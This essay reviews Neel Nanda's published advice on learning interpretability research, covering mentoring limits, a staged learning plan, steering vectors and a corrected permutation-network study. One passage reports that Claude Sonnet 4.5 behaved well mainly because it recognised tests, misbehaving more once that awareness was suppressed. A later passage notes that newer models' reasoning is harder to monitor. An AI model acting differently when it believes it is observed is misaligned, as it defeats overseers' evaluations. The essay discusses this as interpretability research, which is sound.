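# Neel Nanda's public guides to doing research, and how far writing can stand in for a mentor

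## Why researchers publish advice they would otherwise give in person

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at the AI lab Google DeepMind. In 2024 and 2025 he published an annotated reading list, four posts on how he does research and a long guide to entering his field, mostly for people he will never supervise. Other senior researchers have written similar advice, some decades ago. Nanda also trains junior researchers in person on a regular schedule, so his written advice can be compared with the advice he gives in person.

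Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how an AI model works by examining its internals. A language model contains billions of weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and it computes more numbers, called activations, each time it processes an input. Most machine learning research ignores both and studies only the model's inputs and outputs; Nanda puts the share at 99% in his guide *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025). An interpretability researcher might instead look for a pattern in the activations that makes a chat model refuse harmful requests, then delete the pattern and see whether the refusals stop.

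The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in September 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Nanda was 26 at the time, with about four years in the field and no PhD. He had been roughly the fourth person on the interpretability team at Anthropic, another AI company, and had joined DeepMind expecting to do his own research, but the team's lead stepped down a few months later and he ended up in the job. He attributes most of this to luck, because people who enter a tiny, fast-growing field early quickly become some of its most experienced members. In a field where four years makes someone senior, there are few senior people, and hundreds of newcomers could use their time.

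New researchers often lack help with decisions that have no obvious right answer, such as whether a problem is worth three months of work or whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug. Researchers call the ability to make these decisions well research taste. In *My Research Process* (2025), Nanda defines it as the intuitions and judgement that guide open-ended decisions throughout a project, from choosing the problem to choosing the next experiment. He thinks taste is slow to learn because it can take a long time to find out whether a decision was good. A coding mistake usually shows up within minutes or hours, but a bad choice of project can take months to become apparent, so a learner gets far more practice at correcting code than at choosing projects.

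Much of taste is also tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but find hard to put into words. In *How to win a best paper award*, the computer security and machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2026) describes good researchers as feeling a pull towards the right approach before they can fully say why. An apprentice can absorb some of this by watching someone and taking corrections, but it is much less clear that a reader can. Nanda is fairly optimistic, since he holds that taste is neither mystical nor innate and that most of it is learned. But he is less optimistic about teaching people to design a good experiment, and writes in the guide, "Honestly, I'm not sure how to teach it other than through experience."

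### Eight places

Nanda does most of his mentoring through MATS, a training programme that pairs junior AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for several months. (AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.) MATS's *Summer 2026* page announces the programme's biggest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. That is close to one mentor per fellow, which suggests that this form of teaching scales badly. It is also expensive, since MATS offers a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 of computing, plus housing, food and travel.

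Nanda carries far more than the average load, but his part of the programme, his "stream", still has room for only about eight people at a time. Applicants first spend around 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they choose, and send him a write-up of what they learned. The top 32 or so enter a five-week online phase, which ends in a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight of them go on to 12 weeks of supervised research in person. Nanda gave these figures for the round that opened in the summer of 2025, and *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, a staff announcement (Ha, 2025), repeats the 32 and the 8 for the next one. So about three in four of the people who reach the online phase do not get a place in the supervised phase. In one earlier round, five of those who missed out found other mentors within MATS, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their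 sprint projects into papers.

The supervision takes little time. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he puts the eight into pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, which he fits into about one evening. Over 12 weeks that comes to 18 hours of scheduled conversation per pair. He often does not read their code. He supplies judgement that he spent years acquiring but can apply in minutes, and he tries to select people who can manage the rest by themselves. The limit of eight is not strict, since he finds it hard to make people move on and had about 16 at the time of the interview. By then he had mentored around 50 people in four years, a figure MATS later put at about 60.

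When people write to Nanda asking for mentorship, he emails them all the same answer, that he mentors mainly through MATS. He has sent it so often that he told 80,000 Hours he should put it on his website. He will often answer a question that takes under a minute, but he has a high bar for anything longer. He suggests they write to someone less prominent, such as a paper's first author or someone who joined his team in the last six months, because junior researchers have more time and still know plenty that a beginner does not. This is sensible, but it mostly shifts the requests to other researchers, whereas any number of people can read a published guide without waiting for a reply.

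### The posts, in order

The first guide was a reading list, which Nanda made in 2022 and replaced in 2024 with *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*. He names the papers that matter to someone with limited time, says which parts to study and which to skip, and adds his own complaints. In the 2022 version, he explained that he was publishing his opinions because he had "benefited a lot" from hearing other researchers' unfiltered views, especially when he was new to a subject. Researchers normally share such views in conversation, and formal literature reviews tend to leave them out.

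The process sequence followed in the spring of 2025. Nanda published the first post, *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), on 26 April. It divides a research project into stages, and his stated goal was to "demystify the process" for people who find research messy and intimidating. A post on the mindsets a researcher needs throughout came a day later, and then the one on taste. At the end of the taste post, Nanda promised that the fourth would be about choosing a research problem and offered a draft to readers who didn't want to wait. The fourth post was instead *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), which appeared on 12 May and deals with turning results into a paper. Nanda's list of the sequence on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, has four posts and does not include the piece on choosing a problem.

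The guide came next. Last updated on 2 September 2025, it takes a reader from the basics through first projects to jobs. In it, Nanda says he wants to convey "a productive mindset and concrete steps that I think will work well". He gave another motive in the 80,000 Hours interview. An advising call had tipped him towards AI safety as a student by putting him in touch with established researchers, who turned out to be sane people doing work that made sense to him. He hopes that public appearances can give strangers a little of the same experience.

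Advice in this field goes out of date quickly. In the 2024 list, Nanda called sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's activations into separate concepts that people can recognise, one of the most promising tools in the field. By September 2025 he was describing small refinements of them, including some he had worked on, as the tail end of a fad. Three months later, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems with a direct bearing on safety. Anthropic's team has since made a similar change, as Jack Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Someone who met Nanda every week would have heard him change his mind as it happened, while a reader has to notice the date on the page. Nanda heads the part of the guide that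 will date fastest, on learning with language models, with a note that he expects it to go out of date soon.

He is equally open about the limits of his advice. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he warns that the first process post is "massively flavoured by my own subjective experience and may not generalise to you". He wrote it for interpretability researchers and hopes that it also suits other empirical sciences where experiments give quick answers. The guide is "deliberately highly opinionated" and links heavily to his own work, for which he apologises. When Wiblin asked him whether career advice generalises at all, Nanda distinguished advice to an individual from advice to an audience, and agreed that an audience should take his with "a mountain of salt". The same advice can help one reader and harm another. Worse, he thinks readers lean towards whichever half of the advice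 they already overdo, so cautious readers notice the case for caution. He therefore describes both extremes and says where between them he would stand. This is reasonable, but readers still have to work out which extreme is theirs, and they are likely to get that wrong.

Nanda says his advice on research is better grounded than his advice on life, because he has watched a decent number of people learn to do research. He concedes that he filters for a certain kind of person, but this may matter more than he allows. Most of them got through a selection process based on unsupervised work, and he chose them partly because they could manage without him. They also had a weekly meeting to catch their worst errors, so his advice was more likely to work for them than for a beginner working alone.

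### A voice memo and 200,000 tokens

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, his first post on the subject, Nanda thanks four people for help and feedback, and then "my co-author Gemini 2.5 Pro", at that time Google's leading language model. He had given the model a long voice memo and 200,000 tokens (roughly 150,000 words) of his past blog posts. Presumably the memo supplied what he wanted to say and the old posts supplied his manner and earlier thinking, but he does not explain what each was for, or say how many of the final sentences are the model's.

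In the 80,000 Hours interview, five months later, Nanda says that he finds it easier to think aloud than to type, and that language models handle rambling speech well. When writing, he gives a model a long memo and a saved prompt. The prompt can tell the model to write a draft, criticise it or ask questions about it, guess his answers and then redraft, so that he only has to read the second version. To get honest criticism, he pretends that someone else wrote the text and asks the model to be brutal. The feedback on one blog post included sections titled "Slight Smugness" and "Air of Arrogance". In the guide, he tells learners to use models for feedback, brainstorming or a first draft, but not to have them simply write the whole thing.

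Talking through a first draft can make advice quicker to publish. Carlini wrote his essay because people at a cryptography conference kept asking him what he does differently to win awards. He told them it was mostly luck, later felt he owed them a more useful answer, and took eight months to produce one. The time it takes is often why busy researchers never publish such answers. If an evening of talking gets Nanda most of the way to a draft, writing a guide takes him about as much time as one week of mentoring, and he only has to do it once.

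The time savings have limits, however. Nanda does not say how long the post took him. He published four posts in just over two weeks, but a draft of the whole sequence was circulating before the last one came out, so it is hard to tell from the dates how many hours he spent. The model also had a lot to work from, since the memo drew on more than 20 papers that Nanda had supervised and the 200,000 tokens came from years of blogging done the slow way. A language model makes it easier for someone with that much material to restate what he knows. It helps much less when a researcher has never written the knowledge down in any form, which is true of tacit knowledge by definition.

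### Older and parallel advice

Scientists were publishing this sort of advice long before Nanda. The best-known example is "You and Your Research", a talk that the mathematician Richard Hamming gave in 1986 about his years at Bell Labs. Hamming used to ask colleagues at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and later why they were not working on them. A less quoted point, and perhaps his most useful, is that a problem is important only if someone has a plausible way to attack it. Time travel is not an important problem by this test, even though it would have enormous consequences. Hamming had in mind scientists who could already do research but worked on minor problems. Nanda is advising beginners who cannot yet do research, so he tells them nearly the reverse, to pick unambitious projects and leave taste for later.

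In "Research as a Stochastic Decision Process", Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, argues for starting a project with whatever removes the most uncertainty per unit of time, rather than with the easy parts. If a project needs two week-long steps, one with a 90% chance of working and the other with a 30% chance, someone who takes the safe step first will spend 1.9 weeks on average before finishing or giving up. Taking the risky step first reduces the average to 1.3 weeks, with the same chance of success. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda has his readers ask themselves much the same question: "am I getting enough information per unit time?"

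Chris Olah, who hired Nanda at Anthropic, wrote exercises that replace the slow feedback on research taste with a quick substitute. For example, a learner lists research ideas and a mentor scores them, so the learner finds out in an afternoon where they disagree. Nanda credits Olah as the inspiration for the taste exercises in his guide. A mentor's score only approximates how a project would have turned out, though, and the learner still needs someone to provide it.

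Carlini also measures a paper's worth by the number of months before someone else would have done the same work equally well. By that standard, a competent paper on a fashionable question may be worth almost nothing, and he urges researchers to look for work that only they would do. Like Nanda, he limits his advice to his own field. He ranks good taste in problems above every other skill, and says that excellent PhD advisers are the ones who teach it and that he is not one of them.

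## Learning to do research without a mentor

Nanda values research taste as highly as Carlini does, but his guide leaves it for later. He wants beginners without a mentor yet to learn only what they need to run an experiment, then start doing research straight away. His plan has three stages with time limits, because beginners tend to spend too long preparing.

### Three stages

The first stage covers the basics and lasts at most a month of full-time work, which Nanda counts as about 200 hours, or 20 weeks at ten hours a week. He assumes the learner already knows basic Python and some machine learning. The learner studies linear algebra, codes a small language model from scratch, and does selected chapters of ARENA, a set of coding tutorials.

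Nanda lists four techniques as essential. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the answer. Linear probes are simple classifiers that detect a concept in the activations. The other two are using a sparse autoencoder and looking up the texts that most strongly activate a given part of a model. Learners can get help with the code as long as they can explain each technique correctly. Nanda recommends skimming most papers and reading at least one in full. The most common mistake he sees among academic types is reading for months before writing any code.

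The learner then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. The easiest way to get an idea is to extend a published paper, for example by reusing its data to look for the refusal pattern in a newer model. Another option is to take a model that someone has trained to keep a word secret and try every available method of finding the word. After each project, the learner spends at least an hour going over what worked and what didn't. Nanda warns against getting attached to the first project because it "was probably badly chosen!"

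In the third stage, projects become sprints of one to two weeks. Each sprint ends with a review of an hour or two, after which the learner switches projects unless there is a good reason to continue. A project that keeps passing these reviews grows into a full piece of research.

Other researchers give similar advice. In *Zen and the Art of AI Research*, Morris (2026) tells beginners that their exact topic hardly matters and that they can read too many papers. He advises them to try solving the problem first and turn to the literature only when they run out of ideas. Nanda would probably accept this for a throwaway project. For anything more serious, he wants people to check first whether someone has already done the work, since language models have made that quick.

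### Fast feedback first

The order of the stages follows from how long it takes to find out whether a decision was good. Nanda sorts the skills of research roughly like this:

| Time to feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging an experiment; interpreting its result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
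| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to drop a direction; recognising a bad idea without trying it |
| Months | Having good research ideas |

A learner gets much more practice at the fast skills than at choosing projects. Nanda thinks a learner who is exploring should make a new plot every few minutes. Even at one every ten minutes, the learner would get about 30 results in a five-hour day. In 12 weeks of sprints, the same person chooses a project between six and twelve times. Practice at choosing accumulates so slowly that Nanda tells beginners to "cheat" by taking their early ideas from papers or from a mentor. When a reader asked how a beginner could tell a new question from one with an obvious answer, Nanda replied that this was a matter of taste and recommended "just not caring" at the start.

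I think the principle is sound, but quick feedback only corrects mistakes that the learner can see. A crash is obvious, but a chat model given input in a format it doesn't expect may perform only slightly worse while the results become worthless. Nanda allows for this in his list, where he marks subtle bugs, and results that don't support the researcher's claim, as slower to learn to spot, even though the experiments take minutes. Someone working alone could make the same mistake in all twenty throwaway projects without noticing it.

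### When to give up

Nanda gives explicit limits for when to change course. In a throwaway project, a learner who has gone two hours without learning anything should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends it is fine to pick another problem. The limits are looser in the third stage, where the learner should try a different approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously consider dropping the project after two days.

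Several habits support these limits. Before any experiment that will take more than half an hour, the learner stops to think of faster ways to get the same information. When stuck, the learner sets a five-minute timer and lists things to try, or goes back to reading the model's outputs. Nanda also warns against switching too readily, because people who do so never learn how to get unstuck.

The hard part is knowing whether one has learned anything. Even Nanda's team of professionals got this wrong for months. In 2024 they worked on sparse autoencoders and tracked how accurately the tool could rebuild a model's activations from a small number of concepts. The scores improved, but in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024. The two-day rule should have made the team question the work in the first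 week, but they continued for six months, presumably because a rising score feels like progress.

Nanda's team learned more from sparse autoencoders once they tested them on specific tasks. For example, they predicted that a classifier built on a sparse autoencoder would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for the real goal. A good one would change the researcher's mind about whether the work was making progress. The team now allows about two weeks of open-ended exploration before looking for such a test, which is as long as the longest sprint in the guide. Before starting the timer, beginners could write down what would count as having learned something.

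### Making a model happier

In one exercise from the first stage, the learner makes a steering vector that makes a language model's writing happier. A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The learner can use GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny language model from OpenAI.

The learner first has a larger language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then runs them all through GPT-2 Small and records the activations at the middle layer. At that point the model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as 768 numbers. The learner averages these over the happy prompts, averages them over the sad prompts, and subtracts:

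v = mean(happy) − mean(sad)

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being in English, mostly cancels out, so v should point from sad towards happy. While the model writes, the learner adds αv to its activations at the same layer, where the number α sets the strength. With α at zero, the model behaves normally. A second language model then rates how happy the text seems, and the rating should go up.

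Nanda warns the learner to leave out the first token of every prompt, because its activations are often enormous and behave oddly. If every happy prompt had 10 tokens and every sad one had 20, the first token would make up a tenth of each happy average but only a twentieth of each sad one, so a twentieth of that enormous vector would remain in v. The learner would then be steering partly by the length of the prompts. Nanda also advises trying many values of α, since the model's behaviour varies a lot with it. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the text usually becomes incoherent.

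A higher rating completes the exercise, but a piece of research needs much more, according to the guide. The most important check is whether steering beats simply telling the model to be cheerful. To keep the comparison fair, someone who tries 20 values of α should put similar effort into finding a good instruction. Steering with a random vector of the same length is another useful control. Nanda cites a published method for removing knowledge from a model, which its inventors thought depended on a meaningful direction in the activations. Later researchers found that the added vector was simply large enough to break the model, and that a random one worked equally well. The learner should also record which claims came before the results, and publish some randomly chosen outputs along with the best ones.

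The same subtraction has worked on a leading model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, its rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues recount that when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda says the vector came from a single pair of prompts, one describing a test and the other a real user. This method is simpler than the beginner's exercise, and he points out that years of ambitious reverse-engineering contributed nothing to it.

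### A tutor that flatters

The guide tells learners to use language models at almost every step, and to pay for a good one if they can. Nanda's favourite exercise is to give a model a survey of the field, explain a technique to it, ask what is wrong with the explanation, and repeat until it finds no more errors. Because models tend to flatter, he recommends presenting the work as someone else's, as he does with his own drafts. One of his sample prompts starts with "Some moron wrote this thing".

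This probably does make the feedback harsher, but not necessarily more accurate. A prompt that implies an explanation is bad may lead the model to find fault with a good one, and a beginner often can't tell which criticisms are right. Nanda suggests asking two models and trusting the points they agree on, or asking for quotations from the paper and checking them, though he admits he often doesn't bother. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since different models are trained on much the same text. He is more doubtful about asking a model to attack one's research arguments, which he says "probably won't work, but might be helpful".

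Nanda says learners working through a tutorial may ask a language model questions but must not copy code from it, because finishing the exercises is not the point. In research, he thinks it is a mistake not to have a model write much of the code, but he recommends rewriting the key experiments by hand before publishing them. He noticed that his MATS trainees had become much better within six months, and he attributes much of the improvement to better language models. This is plausible, but he had no comparison group, and stronger applicants or his own practice at mentoring could also explain some of the change.

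### Stage zero

In a comment on the guide, a recent graduate starting out alone asked whether a newcomer should spend hours, days or weeks on a "Stage 0" of choosing a field, since all the later steps depend on that choice. Nanda replied that one of the best ways to choose is to start learning the basics. Many newcomers spend a weekend on the project for their MATS application, and he expects this to teach them more about whether they want to do the work than reading and thinking would. The graduate found the reply helpful and described a familiar loop in which each article recommended something different and nothing got done.

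Nanda limited his answer to personal fit. A weekend of steering GPT-2 can show someone whether they enjoy the work, but it gives little evidence about whether the field will make AI safer. For that, he recommends reading the key recent papers in each area. I think one weekend is also a small sample, since a beginner who spends it fixing software problems may conclude that they dislike interpretability when they have hardly tried it.

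Newcomers were still getting much the same advice a year later. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) collected suggestions, mostly from one-to-one conversations at a conference in Oxford, and summed them up as "Do things. Ideally with other people." The second sentence usefully adds to a plan that someone can follow entirely alone, because other people can question a newcomer's views, and the newcomer then corrects them sooner.

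### What has gone out of date

Nanda was right to put dates on many of his recommendations. In September 2025 he suggested Qwen3, a family of Chinese models with downloadable weights, as the default model to study. That advice has aged fairly well, since Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, offer a public demo of one of their tools that uses a newer Qwen model. The models he recommended as tutors, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now old, but the general rule to use the best model one can afford still holds.

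Nanda remarks that one can often guess how a model solves a problem by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. That remark has also dated, though less obviously. By December 2026 Lindsey was reporting that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the chain of thought is still a quick first step, but a learner should trust it less than the guide suggests.

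Research topics also go out of date. Nanda warns that the field has fads, which are popular for a year or so, and that newcomers catching up on the literature often don't notice that most people have moved on. His examples include small refinements of sparse autoencoders and the study of tiny models trained on artificial tasks like modular arithmetic, where he made his own name. Researchers have already shown that such models can sometimes be understood, and he doubts that further details will apply to real ones. He also includes work that traces which parts of a model carry out a task, because researchers who found the parts often had no clear next step. He puts this warning after the throwaway projects, where novelty doesn't matter.

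In December 2025, Nanda added a note at the top of the guide linking to his team's new, more pragmatic approach. The guide had already called the dream of completely reverse-engineering a model "basically doomed", so the note mostly extended his position. He left the date as 2 September and didn't rework the curriculum, which now fits his views less well. The guide lists sparse autoencoders as essential and steering vectors as nice to have. In the December talk, Nanda says sparse autoencoders are good for finding things nobody expected, but work less well than steering vectors and linear probes when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. His team now advocates "method minimalism", trying the simplest methods first and adding complexity only when they fail. A learner starting today should probably treat steering vectors as essential too.

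One commenter on the team's post objected to the new direction, arguing that the greatest discoveries come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their work would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The discussion of *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a related objection that if interpretability research has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever wins the comparison, even if it explains nothing. This is a serious worry for a field deciding what to fund, but I think it matters less for beginners, who badly need a way to test whether they are wrong.

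Nanda's pessimism about full understanding may also be becoming outdated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis, but it has some practical support. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, although they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If Cammarata is right, newcomers can study a network's own neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder. Nanda did tell readers to treat his list of fads as nudges and to ignore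 it if they believed in a research direction.

Newcomers will also meet tools that did not exist when he wrote. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in May, use one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to try to rebuild the activation from that description. The team released trained versions for popular open models, so a beginner could use one in a project of a few days. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe, shows which concepts a model represents partway through its computation, and its code is also public. They ask readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

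The order of the skills may also need to change eventually. Nanda's guide starts with writing and running experiments, but Cammarata wants AI agents to run interpretability experiments on a large scale. If agents take over most of that work, learners will have to choose problems and judge results much sooner than Nanda planned. They will still need some practice debugging by hand, because otherwise they are unlikely to notice when an agent's steering vector captures prompt length instead of the intended concept.

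## Running a project and writing it up

A full project includes choosing a problem and writing up the result, whereas in a throwaway project the learner borrows the problem and usually skips the write-up. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda divides a project into four stages and gives each one a goal, so a researcher who doesn't know what to do next can at least check what the current stage is for.

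| Stage | Goal | Time to move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Choose a problem | There is a problem to start on, which a mentor can often supply |
| Exploration | Gather information | The researcher can write down definite hypotheses and say what evidence would count for or against them |
| Understanding | Test the hypotheses | The researcher is fairly convinced that they are true or false |
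| Distillation | Reduce the findings to a few well-supported claims and write them up | The case would persuade a sceptic; if writing exposes gaps, the project goes back a stage |

A project might start with a vague question, such as what changes inside a language model when its developers train it to chat. After some exploration, this could become a testable hypothesis, for example that the model stores a summary of the user's message in the marker that ends the user's turn.

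Junior researchers often get stuck before they reach that point. Nanda thinks this is because they believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They expect to have a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel bad when they have neither. He tells them that this is normal, and that working out what is going on often takes more than half of a project. They need a stock of standard ways to get more information, such as rewording the prompt or plotting the data differently. This advice is useful because it gives a stuck person something to do. But a learner can't use it to tell whether a project needs more exploration or has nothing to find, so they still need the time limits for giving up.

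### Twenty ideas

To generate ideas, Nanda suggests setting aside at least an hour and writing at least 20 in a blank document without worrying about quality. A running list of odd results from earlier sprints and points that seemed confusing in papers can help. The learner then scores the ideas, preferably with a mentor or collaborators, and questions the best ones before committing to any. A good question to ask, drawn from his advice on speed, is how to find out as quickly as possible if an idea is doomed.

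This procedure's weakness is that someone working alone scores the ideas with the same undeveloped taste that produced them. Nanda warns that novices often become confident in their good ideas well before they learn to doubt their bad ones. He thinks it can be a good lesson to pursue an idea that seems certain once or twice and discover that it was wrong. The sequence has no post on choosing problems, so readers get relatively little further help with this.

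### Being right and being quick

Nanda wants researchers to keep three mindsets throughout a project: truth-seeking, prioritisation and moving fast. He doesn't expect anyone to be close to perfect at any of them.

Truth-seeking takes deliberate effort because researchers who aren't sceptical enough feel as though they are just doing research. Nanda says that resolving to be more sceptical rarely works, so he recommends exercises. In one, the researcher spends five minutes listing ways a hypothesis could be false before testing it, then designs experiments to check the most serious ones. In another, the researcher imagines an obnoxious sceptic and asks what result would leave the sceptic with nothing to say.

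Researchers should test the boring explanation separately. Suppose that deleting an early layer of a model stops it from answering questions about dates. The layer might store dates, but it might also be essential for every input, in which case deleting it would ruin answers on other subjects too. One experiment with unrelated questions would settle this. Nanda often dismisses papers because he can see a boring explanation that the authors never tested.

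Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless for lack of scepticism. He reads and supervises a lot of papers, mostly in one young field, but he doesn't describe a sample or a standard for counting a paper as useless, so the figure is his opinion rather than a measurement.

His warning about exciting results has a firmer basis, because it follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all results are true, and 10% of the true ones look exciting, compared with 30% of the false ones. Out of 200 results, 10 would be true and exciting and 30 would be false and exciting, so an exciting result would have a 25% chance of being true. The numbers are invented, but an exciting result is less likely to be true than results in general whenever false results are more likely than true ones to look exciting.

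To prioritise, Nanda writes down goals on three timescales. In the chat model project, the goal for the coming months might be to learn what chat training changes, for the next few weeks to find where the model summarises the user's message, and for the next few days to get one classifier working. He recommends a rough plan with a time estimate for each step, which should take no more than a few hours to write. Researchers should check at least once a day that they are working on the right thing, and once a week review their progress, what took the most time, what blocked them and what still confuses them. He separates planning from doing so that researchers can work for the rest of the day without wondering whether they chose correctly.

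Researchers move fast mostly by running quick, decisive tests first. They can debug code on a tiny model, or train on a small amount of data to see whether there is any effect. Several crude experiments that could each rule out the idea are usually worth more than one careful experiment that takes weeks. Nanda also suggests that researchers log their time for a day or two and look for tasks to automate.

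Speed and rigour conflict, and Nanda has no formula for balancing them. He points out that some ways of going faster, such as choosing better experiments, don't make the work sloppier. His main answer is to raise the standard of proof as the project goes on. During exploration, it is fine to study a single prompt and to believe something false for a while, as long as new information keeps coming in. In the understanding stage, he expects numbers and randomly chosen examples, and in the distillation stage, he expects enough evidence to convince a sceptic.

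This is sensible, since a mistake that lasts two days does little harm, while a published one can mislead other people for years. But it assumes that later experiments will expose a false belief. Some false beliefs lead to correct predictions, and one got into a paper Nanda supervised.

### A prediction that came true

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied small networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of shuffling a set of objects. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and two shuffles in a row always have the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles, a and b, and has to output the combined one, written ab.

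Nanda had predicted how the network would do this before the key evidence came in. Building on another researcher's idea, he worked out a complete algorithm based on representation theory, a branch of mathematics that replaces each shuffle with a matrix, or grid of numbers. Multiplying two of the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for shuffle a. According to the prediction, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and gives each possible answer c a score:

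score(c) = tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹))

The shuffle c⁻¹ undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ cancels ab, every card ends up where it started, and the trace takes its largest possible value.

The evidence looked excellent. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. When the team deleted the part of the neurons' activity that matched ρ(ab) in the larger set, the network's error rose from almost zero to well above that of random guessing. Deleting the parts the theory classed as noise did not hurt the network's performance and often improved it. The team found the same signs in networks trained on six other systems of this kind. Nanda recalls in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* that he "felt very confident".

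In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a different algorithm. They plotted the raw inputs to individual neurons and noticed that most received only a few distinct values. The values corresponded to cosets, which here are sets of shuffles that share a feature, such as moving the card in slot 5 to slot 1.

Their simplified example shows how a neuron can use this. Suppose it has to detect whether two shuffles together move the card in slot 5 to slot 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some slot j, and the second moves whatever is in some slot k to slot 1. The card therefore arrives in slot 1 only if j and k are the same. The neuron adds one number for each shuffle:

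| Slot (j or k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for the first shuffle, by j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for the second shuffle, by k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If j and k match, the two numbers cancel and the neuron doesn't fire. Otherwise, the sum is positive or negative. The neuron fires on positive sums, and a partner with the signs reversed can fire on negative ones. Checking all 25 combinations of starting slot and final slot is enough to identify any shuffle, so the network never has to multiply matrices.

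The earlier evidence had fitted because both algorithms produce similar scores. For the larger set of matrices, the trace equals the number of cards that end up where they started, minus one. A network that counts how many cards c and ab send to the same slot therefore gives scores that rise and fall exactly with the trace. Stander and colleagues concluded that most of the earlier evidence was consistent with both accounts, and they could not replicate the rest, including signs that the network multiplied matrices. In their acknowledgements, they thank Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

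Stander and colleagues also found a test on which the two accounts differed. The network's neurons normally turn negative sums into zero. If all that matters is whether a sum is zero, making the negative sums positive instead should do no damage. When they made this change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the error fell, which nothing in the matrix account predicts.

The correction was also incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks on the five-card task and tried to turn each explanation into a proof that a network reaches some minimum accuracy. The coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0%. Their own explanation, which combines the two earlier ones, guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and they claim to understand only about half of the 100. A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute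 the coset explanation, since a correct explanation can also yield 0% if the proof is too loose. More worryingly, when Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not be true, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

Later work supports part of Nanda's prediction. Wu and colleagues agree that each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, one of the basic sets of matrices from which all the others can be built. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that training leads to this in a simplified network that sees every possible pair of inputs. Chughtai and colleagues had identified the right mathematical components but were wrong about how the network combined them.

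A confirmed prediction is only strong evidence if the rival explanations predict something else. In Bayesian terms, what counts is the ratio

P(result | matrices) / P(result | cosets)

If two explanations both make a result 90% likely, the result can't help researchers choose between them, however early or precisely someone predicted it. Predicting a result in advance prevents researchers from inventing a story to fit the data, but it can't rule out an explanation that nobody has thought of.

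Nanda recommends several different kinds of evidence, and he judges how different they are by asking how well one result would let him predict the next. The paper listed four kinds, but they all measured the network against the same matrices, so they were less independent than they looked. The networks also learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size, which surprised the authors. In Wu and colleagues' later explanation, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common set and at least 100 for the rare one. Nanda now tells researchers to look for unexplained anomalies, like this difference in how often the two sets were learned, before they leave the exploration stage.

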